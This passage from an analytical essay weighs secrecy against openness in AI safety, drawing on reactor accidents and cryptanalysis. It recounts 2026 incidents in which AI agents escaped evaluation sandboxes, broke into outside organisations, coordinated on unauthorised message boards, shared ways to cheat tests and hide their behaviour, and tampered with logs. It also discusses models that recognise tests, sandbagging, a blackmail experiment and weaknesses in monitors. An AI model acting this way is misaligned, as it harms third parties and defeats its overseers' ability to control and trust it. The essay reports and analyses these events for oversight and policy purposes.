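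Reactor accidents are also so rare that the accident record could hide a real effect of secrecy. If secrecy doubled the American commercial rate of one meltdown in roughly 5,000 reactor-years, a secret programme would still have about a 41% chance of running for 5,000 reactor-years with no more than one meltdown. Gross used about 125,000 patents in his main test of later citations, so he could detect effects too small to find in any reactor programme's accident record. If a study found clear product losses but no clear safety losses, the difference might therefore reflect only the amount of data.

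Product losses can be unseen too. Szilard admitted that he couldn't name the better ways of separating uranium that his colleagues would have invented if they had known more. So we can't assume that the unseen losses are mostly safety losses.

The people in charge often relaxed secrecy when it threatened to delay a product. Groves allowed the Los Alamos colloquium, the government let contractors share secret inventions, and the owners of secret ciphers gave engineers test vectors. Safety information was less likely to reach the people who needed it, such as Mayak's doctors or the operators of RBMK reactors. Managers with a deadline have a reason to notice that secrecy is slowing the product, but they may go years without a reason to notice a hidden danger. Both patterns have exceptions. The US Navy shared safety information well inside its own programme, and the German physicists did not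 find out about their mistake with graphite while it still mattered.

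## Do the lessons of reactor accidents apply to AI incidents?

In 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta got into other organisations' computer systems. An agent is an AI model that can run programs and take other actions on a computer, often for hours, without a person directing each step. Most cases happened while companies were testing how well their models could break into computers. These tests help companies decide what safeguards a model needs before release.

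The reported damage was small, so these cases are closer to Davis-Besse in 1977 than to Three Mile Island. AI developers could share reports of such precursors through a body like INPO, but their industry differs from nuclear power in ways that might make such a body less effective.

### The cases

The most serious case involved Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and data. In July, OpenAI was testing models on a difficult set of hacking exercises in an environment that should have had no internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems, mainly to look for answers to the exercises. They had set up a message board without permission and used it to divide the work. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports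 that outside investigators found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 attacked Hugging Face directly.

Anthropic's cases were simpler. They happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine in a made-up scenario and retrieve secret text. Anthropic told its Claude models that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that some models then attacked real organisations. One got into a database containing several hundred rows of a company's live data, and another published harmful code that ran on 15 outside computers. Google's Gemini got into three real companies in May in much the same way.

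OpenAI's agents also spent about two months using a little-visited German programming wiki as a message board. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they made more than 15,000 edits, sharing tips on how to cheat in OpenAI's tests and hide their behaviour. Anyone could edit the wiki, so this was misuse more than a break-in. In another case, listed in the AI Incident Database, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine entered nonpublic parts of an Australian Medicare statistics site. Officials knew of no access to personal records.

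| Case | When it happened | When the developer knew | When others learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, one breach | January | August | Public on 9 September |
| Anthropic, three breaches | From April | 23–24 July | Irregular and the victims it could reach on 27 July; public on 30 July |
| Google, three companies | May | Late July at the latest | Public on 18 September, after a newspaper report |
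| OpenAI, German wiki | About two months, including June | Unclear; staff said they had known for weeks | OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September, after a Reuters report |
| OpenAI, Medicare site | 18 June | Unclear | Public in September |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Warning signs from late May; made the connection on 20 July | Hugging Face on 20 July; public on 21 July |
| UK government test of an Anthropic model | By early August | Unclear | Public on 4 August |
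| Meta, one company | By August | Unclear | Public in August |

All four of Anthropic's breaches, and Google's, happened in exercises from one contractor, the Tel Aviv security firm Irregular. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) links Meta's and OpenAI's cases to Irregular too. The link is doubtful in OpenAI's case, because the Hugging Face attack began in OpenAI's own research environment. The UK's AI Security Institute ran its own test and had deliberately given the model internet access.

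### What OpenAI knew before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI has published a technical report with a fairly detailed account of the weeks before the attack. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to the hacking exercises and found a message board. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop.

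On 4 July the agents overloaded an internal service and it failed. Responders found that somebody had taken control of the service. They removed the agents' access and reported the flaw to the software's maker, JFrog. The tests restarted on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. According to OpenAI, the leaders of the July response didn't know that the message board existed or understand why the agents' communication mattered, although other staff had seen it in May and June.

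After Davis-Besse, engineers paid more attention to the valve than to the operators. OpenAI's responders made a similar mistake when they repaired the software the agents had exploited but didn't deal with the agents' behaviour. Security teams have a well-established routine for reporting a software flaw to its maker, and OpenAI followed it within about a day. OpenAI seems to have had no equally clear routine for warnings about how its models were behaving.

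This failure happened inside one company, so OpenAI didn't need a competitor's help to prevent it. An industry exchange would have helped only if it had pushed OpenAI to investigate its own precursor events properly, as INPO's visiting teams try to get nuclear plants to do.

### Would earlier sharing have prevented later cases?

Earlier sharing could have prevented the later breaches in the Irregular cases, but only if somebody had noticed the problem. If Anthropic had caught the January breach and told Irregular, the firm could have closed the connection before the breaches of April and May. But Anthropic didn't find that breach until August, when it was collecting records for an outside investigation. Neither of the two victims it managed to reach in July had noticed anything.

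The breaches were rare and easy to miss. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs and found six that had attacked outsiders. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that before July it had generally checked only a sample of such runs after they finished. A random sample of 10,000 would have had about a 36% chance of including any of the six. The first search also overlooked a set of runs that turned out to have internet access, including the one from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other case as serious.

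News of the problem spread quickly after the first public announcement. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it. Four days later, OpenAI compared its evidence with Hugging Face's and realised that its own agents were probably responsible, and said so publicly on 21 July. Because of that announcement, Anthropic began a review on 23 July and had found three breaches by the next day. It told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told all the affected developers before the end of the month. The fault had gone unnoticed since January, but the companies concerned knew of it about two weeks after Hugging Face's announcement, whereas the Davis-Besse warning had not reached a similar plant after 18 months.

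This is good evidence for publishing incidents, but an earlier announcement might not have prevented many of the known breaches. If OpenAI had told other developers about the warning signs in late May, Anthropic might have searched its records eight weeks sooner. The warning would still have come too late to prevent the January breach, the earliest of the April ones, and probably Google's. It would have been most useful within OpenAI, whose agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

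Google said it hadn't needed to announce the breaches because its safety checks had worked as intended. Its silence until September probably did little harm to other developers, because Irregular had already told those affected and says it fixed the fault. But outside researchers lost about seven weeks in which they could have compared how Gemini and Claude behaved in nearly the same situation.

### The first explanations were partly wrong

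In July, Anthropic described its breaches as mainly operational failures and said Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation. Its researchers had restarted Claude Mythos 5, the model that published the harmful code, from various points in the original run and added clearer signs that the internet was real. The model usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

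The reruns also made the most encouraging result less reassuring. One unreleased model had stopped its attack after identifying the target as real, and Anthropic had cited this in July as a reason for cautious optimism. When the researchers restarted that model, it continued attacking in most runs, so the original outcome may have been luck.

Google's account relies on similar evidence. TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test* reports that Google didn't class the breaches as misalignment, because Gemini stopped in all three cases. Three stops are more convincing than one, but a model that stopped only half the time would still stop in all three cases one time in eight. Restarting Gemini from different points, as Anthropic did with Claude, would be a much better test.

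Early accounts of reactor accidents had the same weakness. The Davis-Besse operators didn't recognise their main mistake in their report, and international experts largely accepted the Soviet explanation of Chernobyl for years. Developers should still report quickly, since Anthropic's first post was useful despite its errors, but somebody needs to check the explanation later.

Outsiders are well placed to do this if they have enough access. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a total of six days' work at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a research group. OpenAI limited their review to 7–13 July, which excluded the earlier warnings and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. David Krueger, a professor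 at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that groups like METR also have to stay on good terms with a company to keep their access.

Anthropic has offered METR better terms, with at least eight weeks, access to records from outside the period of the breaches, and permission for staff to share confidential information. But the company still had to agree to these terms, whereas the commission that investigated Three Mile Island could order witnesses to testify.

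### Who has to report, and who sees the reports?

The strictest reporting duty in force is in the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Nolan gives the deadline as 15 days, or two for the most severe incidents. A voluntary code of practice adds a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, but Meta has not.

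It is less clear how the duty applies to a model that a company has never released, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had sent it a report about the German wiki, but wouldn't say when.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They have 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the law's definition covers only incidents that involve injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, but one part covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires reports within 72 hours to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

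Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the American laws passed so far wouldn't cover these events. He is probably right about the capture-the-flag breaches. The Hugging Face case is less clear, because the agents got around OpenAI's controls and, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), tried to tamper with logs.

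Under these rules, other developers do not receive the reports. California exempts the reports from public records requests and will publish only anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027. An agency that received reports of the same fault from three companies could warn a fourth, but only if its staff were looking for such patterns. The American nuclear regulator had no office to look for them until after the Three Mile Island accident.

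The developers have an industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members agreed in 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. Unlike INPO, it doesn't inspect or rate its members, and the warnings that mattered in July came from OpenAI's public announcement and from Irregular.

In September OpenAI wrote that it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing such incidents and promised to publish a framework, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. The Decoder reports that METR has asked developers to go beyond disclosure by logging incidents systematically and having the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers.

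### How far does the comparison with reactors go?

A lesson about a reactor can stay useful for decades because plants of the same design share its faults and change slowly, but AI models change within months. In Anthropic's simulation of a faulty capture-the-flag exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Many Mythos 5 users would have switched models by the time a committee had circulated a careful report on it.

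Lessons about how to train and test models should last longer. OpenAI found that before the attack, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises in the test that led to it. Those made up 22% of the exercises but 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. Agents that couldn't find a legitimate solution kept looking for other ways to succeed. Anthropic also found that impossible tasks encourage this behaviour, and it now asks outside testers to confirm that each exercise has a solution. Any developer could do the same with any model. Anthropic has also built simulations based partly on what OpenAI published, so at least one competitor has already benefited from the report.

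Competition is a more serious difference. Most American power companies in 1979 had local customers who couldn't switch supplier, so they lost little by helping each other, whereas many AI customers can switch easily. In its July post, Anthropic praised OpenAI for publishing its report, then listed ways its own breaches were less alarming, including that its newest model had stopped. INPO's chief executives compared their plants in private, where they had less to gain from looking better than a rival. Competition can therefore distort what companies publish as well as encourage them to keep quiet.

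An incident report can also reveal what an AI company has built, whereas a power company that reports a stuck valve gives away nothing of comparable value. OpenAI had to disclose an unreleased model that could find previously unknown security flaws, which gave rivals some information about its progress. Too much technical detail could also help attackers. Waiting to publish the details until the flaws are repaired mostly solves that problem, but it doesn't protect commercial secrets.

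On the other hand, AI companies, like nuclear companies, suffer from each other's accidents. After the breaches, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI backed him. A company with excellent controls could face new restrictions because of a careless rival, so it has a reason to help that rival improve. But it may also hope to win the rival's customers, which power companies could rarely do.

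INPO also had a regulator behind it that could close a plant. The European Commission can fine AI developers, but American agencies have no comparable power to stop a developer from training or testing a model. Without the threat of a shutdown, a confidential exchange would depend largely on embarrassment, which wasn't enough at Peach Bottom.

It is also much harder to decide who should belong to an AI exchange. One limited to the largest developers would have excluded Hugging Face, whose announcement led to the other discoveries, and Irregular, which could repair the shared fault. It would also have excluded the wiki's moderators, who began deleting the agents' pages in June. Only reactor operators can act on most of INPO's reports, but an AI agent could attack almost any organisation with a computer on the internet. The victims need to know what happened so they can look for the damage.

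## Do the lessons of open cryptanalysis apply to AI alignment?

A company that calls its AI model aligned, meaning that the model pursues the aims its developers and users intend, is in much the same position as the designer of a new cipher. The product works and its makers have found no serious flaws, but someone else might. Cryptographers usually address this doubt by publishing the cipher and letting others try to break it. AI developers could open their work in similar ways, but some differences between models and ciphers make openness more dangerous for AI.

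### The case for letting outsiders look

Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the AI Futures Project essay on secret AGI, guessed in 2025 that a new capability typically existed for three to nine months before its developer announced it. He expects the delay to grow as companies use their best systems to automate research, because their leaders will fear rivals, public anger and government intervention. The few dozen people checking the system would report to an equally small group of executives and officials, who would decide which worries to take seriously. He is most concerned about faults that lead a system to stop people from noticing or fixing them. Hurried development would probably produce a few of these serious faults among many milder ones, and a single serious fault could be enough to cause a catastrophe if the system were more capable than its makers.

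Kokotajlo suggests that once a company's models reach agreed benchmark scores, it should publish its best internal results and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model it still uses internally. He also suggests that the company should publish a safety case, a document explaining why it thinks it isn't endangering the public, and let employees criticise that document without asking permission.

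He estimates that this would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem. Going from 30 people to 10,000 is an increase of more than 300 times, so the range is reasonable if it counts people. But the number of faults found would grow much less, because competent people tend to miss the same things, as Knight and Leveson's student programmers did.

Kokotajlo used to think that openness would start a race, which a careless developer would win. He now believes that the companies are already racing about as hard as they can and that the Chinese government will learn what is happening by spying, so secrecy would mostly keep the American public uninformed. This argument is more convincing for disclosing that a capability exists than for disclosing the training methods behind it, which a rival could copy. He doesn't want companies to publish their models' weights, the numbers learned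 in training that are needed to run a model.

### What outside reviewers have found

Outsiders have already corrected several safety claims, mostly by working with a developer's permission instead of from published material. The best-documented correction concerns Anthropic's risk report of February 2026. Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating scientific research. The model had reached the top of most of the company's tests of autonomous work, so the argument depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic asked them whether the model, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and reported that none of them thought it could.

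METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes several problems with the survey. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so the result would have been the same if all 16 people had put the chance at 40%. Five people first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, which could have pressured them to sound less worried, though METR saw no sign of strong pressure. One of the five never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted that person as a no. Anthropic also told employees in the survey's opening line that their answers would help rule the danger in or out.

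METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons. It had tested the model itself, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of science. In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) called Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish the conclusion. Anyone could have objected to the small sample, and Anthropic had disclosed the five changed answers. But METR learned about the miscount and the survey's wording only because Anthropic shared unpublished material. METR seems to have reacted similarly to Anthropic's next risk report, in August. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*) says METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk is low.

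Reviewers had a more direct influence on gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights OpenAI released in August 2025. OpenAI had trained the larger model to be harmful, to estimate what criminals could do with it after release. METR (2025) examined the method and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI adopted nine and gave reasons for rejecting the rest. Several concerned ProtocolQA, a test of knowledge about laboratory procedures. An earlier OpenAI model had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA, so a weak version of that test could have led OpenAI to underestimate the danger.

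Reviewers have also attacked the systems that companies use to monitor their own AI agents. A METR employee spent three weeks on part of Anthropic's system in early 2026. Later that year, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks on OpenAI's. Both reviews found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR. That one or two people could find these so quickly suggests that the companies' own staff had missed a good deal. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out another problem that Anthropic hadn't noticed at the time, an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological misuse.

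Scrutiny can also show that a warning was exaggerated. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, AI models read a fictional user's emails and learned that he planned to shut them down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair. Newspapers reported the blackmail, but most didn't emphasise that the researchers had set out to produce it and had closed off the model's other options one by one. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that in July the UK's AI Security Institute criticised many similar experiments for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions. The blackmail experiment's lead author, Aengus Lynch, had said in June that he wanted a shocking demonstration to educate people about the risks. That is a fair purpose, but such a demonstration doesn't show how often a model would behave this way in ordinary use. Critics could make this objection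 because the researchers had published what they did.

### The case for keeping research private

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has supported interpretability research, which studies how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour. But he argued in 2023 that researchers who understand models well enough could make them much more capable, and that people who reach insights that would allow this should keep them private. He proposed a network across organisations whose members would share results freely with each other and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. Soares accepted that keeping results private would slow the research. He guessed that the field was not yet close to dangerous insights, and thought people should worry first about openly published capabilities work.

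Others go further and argue that alignment researchers should share almost any idea about AI only with people they trust. Far more people and money are going into making AI powerful than into making it safe, so an idea useful to both groups would mostly help the larger one. On this view, having a reliable alignment method before dangerously powerful AI arrives matters more than having one quickly. A publication that brings the method forward by six months but dangerously powerful AI forward by eight would leave two months less to prepare.

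Critics reply that ideas which greatly improve capabilities are rare, and that large AI companies ignore most suggestions without strong experimental evidence. Researchers outside those companies often don't know what insiders have already tried, so they tend to overestimate how new their ideas are. Interpretability may also depend less on single insights than on software tools that improve as thousands of people use and modify them. If so, secrecy would greatly slow progress. Nobody has a good rule for deciding whom to trust, either. These are strong objections to keeping everything secret, but weaker objections to Soares's proposal, which is to withhold only the unusual result that would make a large difference.

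In a 2020 paper, Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe questioned whether AI researchers should borrow their publication rules from computer security. Disclosing a software flaw usually helps defenders because the manufacturer can send every user a fix. Some misuses of AI can't be fixed this way. If researchers publish a way to generate convincing fake messages, for instance, no software update can make people harder to fool. Shevlane and Dafoe suggested asking whether attackers would have found the method anyway, whether a defence exists, and how quickly it could spread.

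The objection was about people misusing AI research, so it applies less to reports that a particular model deceives its users. The developer can often retrain or withdraw such a model, usually faster than phone manufacturers removed GEA-1. But a report that explains how to bypass a model's safeguards could help attackers immediately.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought openness about safety measures and a developer's goals was probably good in both the short and the long run. But he thought openness about source code, scientific methods and possibly capabilities could bring competitors so close together that none could adopt a safety measure that caused delay without being overtaken. This is close to the view Kokotajlo later gave up. Much of their disagreement is about how much harder companies could still race, because disclosure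 can't make competition much worse if it is already near its limit.

### No agreed test of success

When someone claims to have broken a cipher, others can run the attack and see whether it produces the key. A cipher also has a fixed specification, so everyone examines the same thing. Alignment has neither advantage. Kokotajlo lists five ways a system could be misaligned. It could have the wrong goals, have the right goals but lose them in unfamiliar conditions, or understand its goals slightly differently from its developers. It could also do exactly what its developers wanted with disastrous side effects, or faithfully serve selfish or reckless developers. A test for one of these failures may reveal nothing about the others.

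Test results are also hard to apply to other settings. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to learn much about a model's behaviour outside the specific settings of a test. Agents that use tools or work with other agents are even harder to test, because more factors can change the result.

Public review of a model is therefore unlikely to end in a verdict as clear as the one on SIKE. But reviewers don't need a complete definition of alignment to find a mistake. Anyone can agree that an agent shouldn't break into a stranger's database, or that a person who didn't answer a question hasn't answered no. The lack of a standard also makes outside judges more valuable in one respect, because without them a developer chooses both the test and the passing mark, and its employees have an obvious reason to find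 the results reassuring when a product is waiting for release.

### Safety methods that improve the product

A published attack may help eavesdroppers read messages encrypted with a particular cipher, but it seldom helps anyone build a better weapon. Alignment methods can be much more useful to competitors. Training models on people's ratings of their answers, a method that alignment researchers helped develop, made chatbots much better at following instructions, which made them much easier to sell. This overlap between alignment and commercial value weakens the argument for publishing every method.

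It is a smaller problem for test results and safety arguments. A competitor gains little from learning that Anthropic's survey lacked an answer below "unlikely". A competitor might gain more from a study of why a model is capable, even one done for safety reasons.

The differential attack on DES is the nearest precedent in cryptography. The designers protected their own cipher against the attack but kept it secret, while other people's ciphers remained vulnerable. An AI company could similarly use a private alignment method to improve its own models while less careful rivals went without it, which would be bad if the rivals' models were the dangerous ones.

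Developers also restrict what outsiders can do with their models. In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic said it had limited Claude's effectiveness at helping people develop frontier language models. Its reason was to avoid accelerating the developers most willing to break its terms. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, pointed out that users might not know when the limit was in effect. An outside safety researcher who builds training software might also run into it and wrongly conclude that the model couldn't do the work.

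### A model may know that it is being tested

A model may behave better if it recognises a test, whereas a cipher behaves the same way whoever is using it. In September 2025 Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* with OpenAI. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about rules against deception before acting, and covert actions, such as secretly withholding information relevant to a task, fell from 13% of test runs to 0.4%. But they also found that the models sometimes realised they were being tested and that this awareness itself reduced covert behaviour, so some of the improvement may have come from recognising tests.

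A developer could greatly underestimate how often a model misbehaves if the model can tell when it is being tested. Suppose it recognises a share r of tests and always behaves well in those. If it misbehaves in a share m of all tests, the rate in the tests it doesn't recognise is m/(1 − r). With m at 0.4% and r at 90%, that rate is 4%, ten times the measured one. Real use would look more like the unrecognised tests. However, nobody knows the true value of r, and a model might also mistake some real use for a test, which would make it behave better in practice than this calculation suggests.

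Anthropic acknowledged in its 2026 risk report that its models might recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe (Kumari, *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*). A model might also do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous abilities, either because a person told it to or to avoid extra monitoring. Anthropic is trying to make its tests more realistic, but says its ways of measuring the problem are imperfect. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk was very low, but found several supporting claims weak and recommended a deeper investigation of the model's awareness of being tested.

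This difference weakens the case for relying on a public contest like the one for AES, because ten thousand people could all be falsely reassured if they ran tests that the model could recognise. Publishing the tests could make them easier to recognise if developers later trained models on text that described them. Reviewers therefore have good reason to keep some tests private.

But it strengthens the argument for letting outsiders see more than a model's answers. For its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the model's raw chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem before answering. METR tried to measure how long a software task the model could complete, and found that the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. A single published score would have hidden this uncertainty.

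### Weights cannot be recalled

Kerckhoffs's principle is hard to apply to an AI model. The weights contain almost everything that makes the model useful, so the developer can't publish them and keep only a small, replaceable secret. In the model card for gpt-oss, OpenAI warned that determined attackers could retrain released models to ignore their safety training, and that the company could not then add protections or revoke access.

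Weak ciphers can also stay in use for decades, as the export-grade ones did, but their owners can ask people to switch. Someone who wants to misuse a model will ignore such a request. Supporters of open weights reply that researchers can study a model much more closely when they have their own copy, without needing the developer's permission or worrying that it will withdraw their access. This benefit may well outweigh the risk for a model with modest capabilities. But I see no equivalent in civilian cryptography to a model that could help make a biological weapon, because the usual result of publishing a bad cipher was that somebody broke it.

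### Which parts could a developer open?

Arguments about openness in AI often treat it as a single choice, but a developer can disclose some things and withhold others.

| What a developer might open | What outsiders could do with it | Main danger | Can the developer take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and alignment methods | Find flaws and use the methods on other models | Rivals may gain capabilities | No |
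| Test results | Check claims and compare models | Details may show attackers what works | No |
| Safety arguments | Find bad reasoning and missing evidence | Small, if the developer removes sensitive details | No |
| Access to a model | Run new tests and repeat old ones | Misuse or copying by users | Yes |
| Weights | Study and modify the whole model | Permanent loss of control | No |

The lesson from cryptography applies best to safety arguments, because outsiders can find mistakes in them, as METR did, and publishing them gives competitors little technical help. It applies worst to the weights of the most capable models. Access to use the models is between the two, since the developer can monitor users and exclude anyone who misuses it. The July 2026 post *Model access for third-parties* argues that safety researchers outside the companies should have nearly the same access as employees.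 According to the post, this would let outsiders direct billions of dollars' worth of AI labour towards safety. A large gap in access would leave them studying older models while the company relied on newer ones.

### Evaluators inside the companies

A company can also show sensitive material to a few outsiders who promise to protect it. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei pledged to bring in independent evaluators with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Later that month both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included working with an outside auditor or evaluator.

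Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two companies already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators objected in an open letter, saying that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anderson made a similar complaint about security evaluators paid by the vendor.

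The arrangement with METR is stronger. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had desks, company laptops and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment staff. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that they can't see customer data, privileged legal discussions or, usually, the design of the models. Anthropic can remove passages in narrow categories agreed in advance but can't veto publication, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the cuts are excessive. In METR's spring review, Anthropic had a general veto but didn't use it. Evaluators in the lowest of three access tiers still need Anthropic's permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

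METR began a study at Anthropic on 12 August, a month before the pledge, to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR finished on 29 October and concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the increase to AI doing AI research. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times about six weeks earlier. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company had apparently already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. Outsiders had therefore gone further than the developer's own claim on one of the most important questions in AI safety.

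But readers couldn't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic let METR publish its overall conclusions freely but removed much of the evidence METR considered most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German reprint of the study, includes METR's warning that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. The researchers were very uncertain how to interpret some of the evidence, so other experts might have reached different conclusions from it.

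These redactions are a small example of secrecy harming safety work more than product work. Anthropic's engineers could still use the removed material to build models, while outside safety researchers lost access to it. The redactions may still have been justified, since publishing the material could have sped up every developer's work, including that of developers with weaker safeguards.

OpenAI signed agreements with four groups on 16 November, and the terms are narrower than Altman's pledge. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. Transluce will spend six weeks examining the company's alignment tests. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings,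 mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo can publish its findings even if they are unfavourable, but it can't use information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the evaluators have no access to the company's internal chat, and that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The congressional investigators who examined the US Navy's reactor laboratories had much wider access.

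Evaluators also depend on employees being willing to talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed this. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but Balesni said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. If they are, the dismissals could make the new evaluations less informative, whatever OpenAI's reason was.

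None of these agreements appears to give evaluators the power to delay a model. They could find a serious fault and the company could still release the model, much as cryptographers saw Dual EC remain in use. Illinois's SB 315 requires audits, and a developer can't abandon a legal requirement as easily as a voluntary pledge, but no completed audit under the law seems to be public yet. An audit would also need to cover models in internal use, because an unreleased model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face.
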